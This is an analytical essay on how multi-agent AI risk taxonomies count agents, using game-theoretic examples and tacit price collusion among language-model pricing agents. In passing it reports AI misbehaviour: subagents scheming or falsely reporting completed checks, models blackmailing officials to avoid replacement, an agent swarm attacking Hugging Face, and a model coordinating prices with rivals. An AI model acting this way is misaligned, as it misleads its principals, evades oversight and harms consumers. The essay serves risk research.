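*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a standard test problem that shows how much communication can help. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They earn 20 if both open the safe door, lose 50 if both open the tiger's door, and lose 100 if they open different doors. They can listen first, which subtracts 2 from their reward, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

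Suppose both agents listen once and each opens the door that sounds safe to it. Both are right 72.25% of the time, both are wrong 2.25% of the time, and they open different doors in the remaining 25.5%. Their average payoff is

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 − 2 ≈ −14.2

If they compare what they heard and listen again whenever they disagree, they need 1.34 rounds of listening on average. The penalties for listening total about 2.7, and opening a door then adds about 17.9, so their net reward is about 15.2. A silent pair can reduce its risk by listening for longer, but every extra round incurs a penalty.

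On this way of counting, the difference between one agent and a team is a matter of degree. If a company gave its agents one goal and a perfect shared memory, they would become a single decision-maker and could not miscoordinate. Conversely, an assistant that loses its notes overnight is like a team of two, one working on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Hammond and colleagues similarly describe the key challenge of coordination as sharing information, and they think the most important research concerns situations where complexity, delay or privacy prevents this.

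Today's language models often fail to share information even when they can talk. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, and found for each a set of facts that supported the right decision only when complete. It compared one model that had all the facts with a team in which each member had one fact. A coordinator questioned one member at a time and made the final decision. Across eight models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in longer documents.

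Park and colleagues limited how much the agents could read and write, so communication was not free in Pynadath and Tambe's sense. The comparison also changed both who held the facts and how the decision was made. Even so, a common goal and a way to exchange messages did not make these teams equivalent to one agent.

### Counting by similarity

Copies of a model may make the same choice without exchanging information. If each of the strangers' assistants thinks the other is more than 75% likely to match its choice, each should book one table, according to the argument for cooperation between near-identical players. Hammond and colleagues trace this argument to *evidential decision theory*, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

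When an AI can expect its copy to do what it does, the distinction between one agent and many weakens because there are fewer separate choices. If both assistants in the restaurant game are certain to make the same choice, only two of the four outcomes are possible. Either both book one table and each user gets 3, or both hold many and each user gets 2. Ana's assistant can reason as if it were choosing for both users, although it has no control over Ben's assistant.

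This does not make copies equivalent to one agent in every game. The two self-driving cars get their passengers the highest average payoff, 4, by splitting up, but identical cars have no way to decide which should take the beachfront. Their best shared policy is to each randomly choose the autobahn with 80% probability, which gives each passenger an average of 3.2.

| Average payoff per user | Separate, self-interested agents | Copies that share the best policy | One agent that controls both |
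|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' bookings | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two cars | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |

Copies do as well as a single agent when the best outcome requires them to act alike, but worse when it requires them to act differently. Similarity also can't make up for missing information. Two identical fish-ordering agents still succeed only 75% of the time, because neither can tell from its own kitchen whether the other is busy. A shared policy may also be uncooperative, as Anthropic found when copies of one model all defected at the same moment.

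Similarity makes it harder to tell whether agents are independent, because shared training can lead them to make the same choices without communicating. A developer can therefore cut every communication channel between its agents and still get fewer independent judgments than it has agents. For example, several fraud detectors might all make the same mistake.

Collusion between instances of one model can reasonably be described in two ways. Suppose two rival restaurants' pricing agents keep prices high because they run on the same model and reason alike. We can say that two agents cooperated when they should have competed, or that one policy was running in two places, and look for the fault in how its developer trained it.

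### Counting by hierarchy

Many products that look like one agent contain several. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among *subagents* and combines their results. A user who talks only to the orchestrator will naturally think of the system as one agent.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the orchestrator is itself a principal. Its subagents have information that it lacks, because each has its own instructions and working memory and might not reveal its reasoning. Subagents may also develop their own goals. Together, these conditions produce *agency loss*, the gap between what a principal intended and what it gets.

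Economists distinguish two ways this happens. In *moral hazard*, an agent takes actions that its principal cannot see. In *adverse selection*, an agent conceals what kind of agent it is before it gets the job. Rauba and colleagues think both terms apply to *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal doesn't share. Moral hazard would include a subagent that secretly sabotages its current task, and adverse selection would include one that behaves well only until it has earned more freedom.

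Suppose an orchestrator planning a banquet asks a subagent to check 100 ingredients for allergens. The subagent checks 20 and reports that all 100 are safe, and the orchestrator passes this on to the user. To an outside observer, this looks like single-agent misalignment, because the system has given its user a false assurance. But the orchestrator acted faithfully toward the user and was itself misled by the subagent.

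Rauba and colleagues argue that an orchestrator cannot observe everything its subagents do without considerable effort. Some object that better technology will solve this, but they reply that there would be little reason to delegate if observation took so little effort. That is a good reply, but the orchestrator often doesn't need to observe everything. If a subagent checks only 20 of 100 ingredients and claims to have checked them all, the orchestrator can ask for evidence on five chosen at random. The subagent avoids detection only if all five are among the 20 it checked, which happens about once in 4,900 attempts. Spot checks are much less useful against a subagent that is behaving well to gain trust, because it will pass them honestly.

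Their claim that private information is harmless when incentives match is too strong. The fish-ordering agents had identical objectives and still failed a quarter of the time, and the teams in *TeamGym* did worse even though nobody gave their members conflicting goals. The evidence that subagents have their own goals is indirect, because much of it comes from tests of models working for people, such as simulations in which models blackmailed officials to avoid replacement. Rauba and colleagues describe their extension to models that supervise other models as forward-looking.

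Small misalignments can add up along a chain of command. The measure of individual alignment (IA) used for delegation games treats the difference between two sets of preferences as a kind of distance. For any ordinary measure of distance, going directly is never longer than going through an intermediate point, so

1 − IA(user, subagent) ≤ [1 − IA(user, orchestrator)] + [1 − IA(orchestrator, subagent)]

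If alignment is 0.9 at both links, the subagent's alignment with the user could be as low as 0.8. After five such links it could be as low as 0.5, though some of the differences may cancel out.

When agents work in a hierarchy, the term "single-agent misalignment" is incomplete unless we specify whose agent we mean. A subagent that faithfully serves a misaligned orchestrator is aligned with its immediate principal but misaligned with the user. The taxonomy could classify their joint work as collusion, while the user would see it as the failure of a single product.

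### Counting by group behaviour

A group may also have aims or abilities that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues call this *emergent agency* and compare it to a termite colony. One termite can't build a mound and probably doesn't have the goal of building one, but assuming that the colony has this goal predicts its behaviour well. They distinguish emergence from accumulation, in which a larger group only does more of what each member already does.

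New capabilities are easier to demonstrate than new goals. An attacker combined two models to write harmful code that neither could reliably write alone, but the goal was the attacker's. Hammond and colleagues also describe separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together, these systems could design dangerous compounds far beyond the scope of any one system.

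Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a social network's moderation bots together push users towards certain political views, although each bot was programmed only to increase engagement or filter posts. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no demonstration of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

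A group can vote its way to a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose the restaurant group accepts a supplier only if it is cheap, safe and reliable, and three agents vote on each requirement separately. If each agent thinks the supplier fails a different requirement, every requirement passes two to one, and the group accepts a supplier that all three agents would have rejected.

| | Cheap? | Safe? | Reliable? | Verdict |
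|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| **Agent 3** | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

The group accepts a supplier that every agent would have rejected. All three applied the company's rule faithfully, so none of them is misaligned. The group may be right, since each agent could have misread one record. If it is wrong, the company can fix this by changing how the agents vote, without retraining any of them.

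Philosophers disagree about whether a group like this is itself an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the debate, whose standard example is a company. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisational chart and decision rules turn its members' separate acts into decisions of the company. Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Christian List, building on work with Philip Pettit, counts a group as an agent if it has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both.

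The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly met List's conditions. On their message board, they shared beliefs, including a false one about the scorer, and aims that many of them adopted and acted on. But they had no settled way of making decisions, and some ignored requests to pause while others left in protest. Anderson's suggestion that the swarm was itself an agent is more plausible for the core that divided up the work than for everyone who used the board. By Dennett's standard, we would have to show that treating this core as one agent predicts its behaviour better than treating it as many agents with a tendency to cheat. Some agents risked their own tasks to help others, which is some evidence for this, though many of them had little to lose.

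A misaligned collective can therefore be a single misaligned agent, at least if "agent" means something whose behaviour we can best predict by assuming it has a goal. This is a problem for the taxonomy because, if the swarm is one agent, its attack is one agent pursuing something its principal does not want. The single-system test would then seem to exclude the attack from the multi-agent risks. A group's behaviour would count less as a multi-agent risk as the group became more completely an agent.

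The taxonomy can avoid this result by counting the members when it applies the test, even if the group they form is also an agent. This is also practical, because a developer can't retrain a swarm directly but can retrain its members, remove their message board or change their decision-making rules.

### Counting in competition law

Competition law faces a similar problem with companies. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they have a complete unity of interest. By analogy, one restaurant group's pricing agents would count as a single competitor, while two rival restaurants' agents would remain separate even if they ran on the same model. The analogy does not fit every case of collusion in the 2025 taxonomy, which can include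 cooperation among one company's agents when the company wanted them to work independently. Legal writing on AI agents also addresses whom to hold responsible for harm. *How to Count AIs* points out that a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so a court could treat any collection of AI systems inside it as one party.

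## Where do other risk classifications draw the line?

Other classifications vary in what they count as a multi-agent failure. Depending on the scheme, a failure counts if an agent has hurt itself, if several people or AI systems are involved, if no single change would have prevented the harm, or if one agent's output has become another's input. The EU's code of practice lists collusion and misalignment together as tendencies of a model, without separating multi-agent from single-agent risks.

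To see how the classifications differ, suppose two restaurants, North and South, have different owners, and each uses a pricing agent that runs on the same company's model. The agents never exchange messages, but each can see the other restaurant's menu. Soon both restaurants charge high prices and keep them high.

Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, because people want rival restaurants to compete. It falls outside the scheme of Reid and colleagues, who cover only agents that one organisation controls.

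### How prices stay high without messages

With the payoffs used earlier, each owner gets 3 per round if both restaurants charge more and 2 if both charge less. A restaurant that undercuts its rival gets 4. Suppose each agent expects its rival to answer an undercut by charging less for good, and values each round's profit at a fraction d of the same profit one round earlier. Keeping the price high is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d). Undercutting is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round. The high price is at least as good when

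3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. An agent that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one will leave its price alone, and it needs no agreement to do so.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar, patient language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level, and that differences between the agents generally weakened this effect. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one would follow.

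The result also depends on how people set the agents up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ended near the monopoly price (what a single owner of all the businesses would charge) in some configurations and at the competitive equilibrium in others.

### Harm to the agent's own goal

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises for it. Each agent pursues its goal through an imperfect metric. A multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could have done well damages its own outcome because of what other agents do.

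In one of Manheim's models, several agents add to a shared total X. Each agent scores a + X while the total stays at or below a threshold T, and a − X once the total passes it. If a is 20 and T is 10, an agent that adds 6 on its own scores 26. If two agents add 6 each, the total is 12 and each scores 8. Neither agent could have crossed the threshold alone or seen what the other was adding. Overfishing works this way when each fleet sees only the fish in its own region.

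Manheim also cites two simple pricing bots on Amazon that raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that one bot always charges 1.3 times its rival's price, and the rival charges 0.99 times the first bot's. Each round multiplies the price by 1.287, so a $50 book passes $20 million in the 52nd round. If the rival had stayed at $50, the first bot would have stopped at $65.

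The bots hurt their own sellers, since nobody buys a textbook at that price. The North and South case also involves two pricing programs that set high prices without exchanging messages, but their owners earn more than they would by competing. Neither agent has made its own outcome worse, so the case fails Manheim's test.

The diners' loss does not change this. Manheim excludes systems that never try to serve social preferences such as fairness, regarding them as more basic design failures. Manheim mentions collusion only to note that the listed failures can stop colluders from benefiting, so the test covers a cartel only if it goes wrong.

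### The number of people and systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify cases by the number of human stakeholders delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to. The number of stakeholders comes first in each label, so a company with ten agents is "single/multi" and the two restaurants are "multi/multi". An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

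AI systems count as separate if they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with much faster connections within each unit than between units. Two instances of one model can easily meet this condition. If the software company instead ran one central service that set both restaurants' prices, the case would become multi/single, even though the diners would pay the same.

This classifies the arrangement without identifying what has gone wrong in it. If North's agent disobeyed its owner and gave away free dinners, the arrangement would still be multi/multi. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that it is also unclear whether a set of systems is "aligned" when each one serves its own stakeholder or when their combined behaviour is what people want. The pricing agents meet the first standard but fail the second if the diners' wishes count.

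Critch and Krueger also explain why success with one user tends to create problems among several. A developer with a powerful system that serves one stakeholder well has an economic incentive to sell copies of it. For example, a company that perfects a pricing agent for North will want to sell it to South too.

### Whether one change would have prevented the harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It classes a harm as structural if it comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

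The strangers who hoard restaurant tables pass this test. If only Ana's assistant switches to booking one table, Ben's still does better by holding many, so both have to change.

The pricing case gets a different result, even though the owners' payoffs are the same. Suppose only North's agent changes, and it now always charges less. South gets 1 if it keeps its price high and 2 if it lowers it, so it lowers it, and the diners' payoff rises from 1 to 6. Changing one agent is enough to end the harm, so the risk is not structural under this wording.

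The conclusion could be reversed in a bigger market. If 50 restaurants charge high prices and one lowers its prices, its tables fill up and the other 49 may have little reason to respond.

Other passages in the same paper favour classifying the case as a structural risk. A footnote places most failures of multi/multi alignment in that category, and a figure describes structural risks as cases where no single agent is at fault. A longer account adds that nobody intends the harm and that it develops slowly enough for people to counteract it. The pricing agents presumably do intend the high prices, though perhaps not the harm to diners.

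The agents might also count as misaligned. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its *developer*, whereas Hammond and colleagues consider what the *principal* wants. "Knowingly" here covers any reason for the harm that is present in the system or its training. If the software company did not want its model to prop up prices, both agents could be misaligned by the first definition while doing exactly what their restaurants want.

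Shah and colleagues accept such overlaps, and describe their four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". The label still matters, because their paper addresses misalignment but not structural risks. They leave structural risks out because these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to fix. That is a fair generalisation, but it fits this case badly because the developer supplies both agents and could retrain them together.

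### Tendencies of a model

The EU's code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists ten "model propensities", or tendencies of a model. The first is misalignment with human intent, the ninth is "colluding" with other AI systems, and the tenth is "mis-coordination or conflict" with them.

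The classification therefore puts miscoordination, conflict and collusion on the same list as single-agent misalignment, from which Hammond and colleagues distinguish them. A separate list of affordances and other sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems, so the classification does not attribute every risk to the model's character. But it provides no test for deciding whether a harm comes from the interaction or from the model.

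Under this approach, the restaurants' model has a propensity to collude. The chapter's glossary does not define the word, and the list does not require the agents to communicate.

However, a propensity is only a possible source of systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A case involving two restaurants would not qualify, but one model that set prices for thousands of businesses might. The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion is not on the list, so a developer would have to identify it as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

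Calling collusion a propensity also suggests that a single score could measure a model's "tendency to collude". Such a score would mislead anyone who relied on it, because pricing agents' behaviour depends so much on how people set them up.

### Incentives, structure and interaction

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. It lists "Multi-agent risks" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" as separate entries in its domain on AI system safety, failures and limitations. The multi-agent entry covers risks that come from the incentives of interacting agents or from the structure of the system that connects them. It mentions conflict and collusion but not miscoordination.

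The pricing agents fit the multi-agent entry because their incentives lead them to collude. They might also fit the entry on misaligned goals, because it covers conflict with ethical standards. However, that entry gives most weight to the goals of designers and users, and the agents' owners are content.

The database's second classification, by cause, records whether an AI or a human caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The restaurants' high prices are an expected result of an AI's decisions after deployment. Overcharging by a single agent would get the same three labels, so this classification does not separate single-agent from multi-agent failure.

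*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) separates single-agent from multi-agent risks by what produces the behaviour. Single-agent risks such as scheming come from one agent's connection to its tools, memory and surroundings. Multi-agent risks arise when one agent's output becomes another's input. The paper sorts multi-agent risks by scale, from local rules of interaction (micro) through groups and networks (meso) to whole populations (macro).

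North's menu price is an output that becomes an input when South's agent reads it. The case is therefore multi-agent even if the agents send each other no messages, and it probably belongs at the meso level, where Pierucci and colleagues put coalition formation.

But if each agent picked a high price without looking at its rival's, one model would be making the same choice twice, without any interaction. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could use the controlled variation that Pierucci and colleagues recommend, hiding each restaurant's prices from the other's agent and checking whether prices fall. If prices stay high, the agents were not keeping them high by watching each other.

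Human cartels rely on watching one another's prices, but seeing rivals' prices may not help language model agents collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the configurations that ended in competition were ones where agents could see rivals' prices and received summaries of past prices. Because the two features came together, it is hard to tell which mattered.

### The verdicts compared

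| Scheme | Test | Verdict on the two restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Could one system cause the harm in essentially the same way, and do people want cooperation? | Multi-agent: collusion |
| Manheim | Did an agent damage its own outcome because of other agents? | No failure, since both owners profit |
| Critch and Krueger | How many stakeholders and how many AI systems are there? | Multi/multi, whether or not anything has gone wrong |
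| Shah and colleagues | Would changing one person or one system have prevented the harm? | Yes, so not structural; possibly misalignment |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Does the model tend to behave this way? | Collusion, in the same list as misalignment |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Does the harm come from agents' incentives or the system's structure? | Multi-agent, in the same domain as misaligned goals |
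| Pierucci and colleagues | Does one agent's output become another's input? | Multi-agent, if the agents respond to each other's prices |

Most of the schemes recognise a multi-agent problem in this case. None requires the agents to exchange messages or has a separate category for agents from the same developer. The schemes differ mainly in whose loss matters. Manheim considers only the agents' own goals, so the diners' loss does not count, while Hammond and colleagues can call the case collusion only by taking the diners' point of view.

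The schemes' purposes explain some of the other differences. Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar remedies, and the EU chapter sets out what a model's developer should examine. Neither purpose requires precisely defined categories.

### Who has to test for it?

A test of one agent cannot find this failure, and may reward the behaviour that causes it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested language models as monopolists and chose GPT-4 based on the results. They then gave each of two competing firms an agent. For each of two sets of instructions, they ran the market 21 times, for 300 rounds each time, and compared prices in the last 50 rounds with the competitive and monopoly prices.

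A model does well in the first stage if it finds the monopoly price, but two copies fail the second stage if they settle on that price. If the competitive price of a dinner is $20 and the monopoly price is $30, two copies that settle on $28 have gone 80% of the way to monopoly.

Results on one kind of safety test are a poor substitute for results on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering direct misuse, planted instructions and misaligned goals. The benchmarks' rankings of the models barely agreed (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

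North's owner can test North's agent but not South's. The developer is the natural party to test for this case because it can run copies of its model against each other before release. It could not test every rival's model this way, so markets with agents from several developers need an outside evaluator with access to all the developers' models.

The EU chapter provides some basis for such tests. Signatories agree to evaluate models in conditions that match their expected use, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. But these commitments concern systemic risks, and the European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it would not cover a small firm that builds pricing software on someone else's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also comply in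 other ways with the AI Act, whose rules for these models the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

Other policy documents rarely cover multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them from the US, and found that these risks were among the least covered subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competing or adversarial agents.

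Whoever configures the agents should test them again, because the developer cannot anticipate every choice of instructions, memory and price data. Telling the agents to avoid collusion may help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that this instruction affected agents' pricing, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban had no reliable effect in their market, so an owner should not assume that the instruction has worked.

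### Who answers for it?

None of these classifications determines who is legally liable. The EU chapter comes closest. It commits developers to assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't give diners a right to a refund.

Collusion would also be hard to prove when agents don't exchange messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* cites a report by Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". An investigator of North and South would find no such proposal, only two sets of prices and perhaps the agents' private reasoning.

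Responsibility could instead depend on what each party could have changed. Either restaurant's owner could have ended the high prices by telling their own agent to charge less, so neither can fairly blame the other. The developer could have tested the two copies together and retrained both. With fifty restaurants, an owner who cut prices alone might achieve little, so the developer and whoever regulates the market would bear more of the responsibility.
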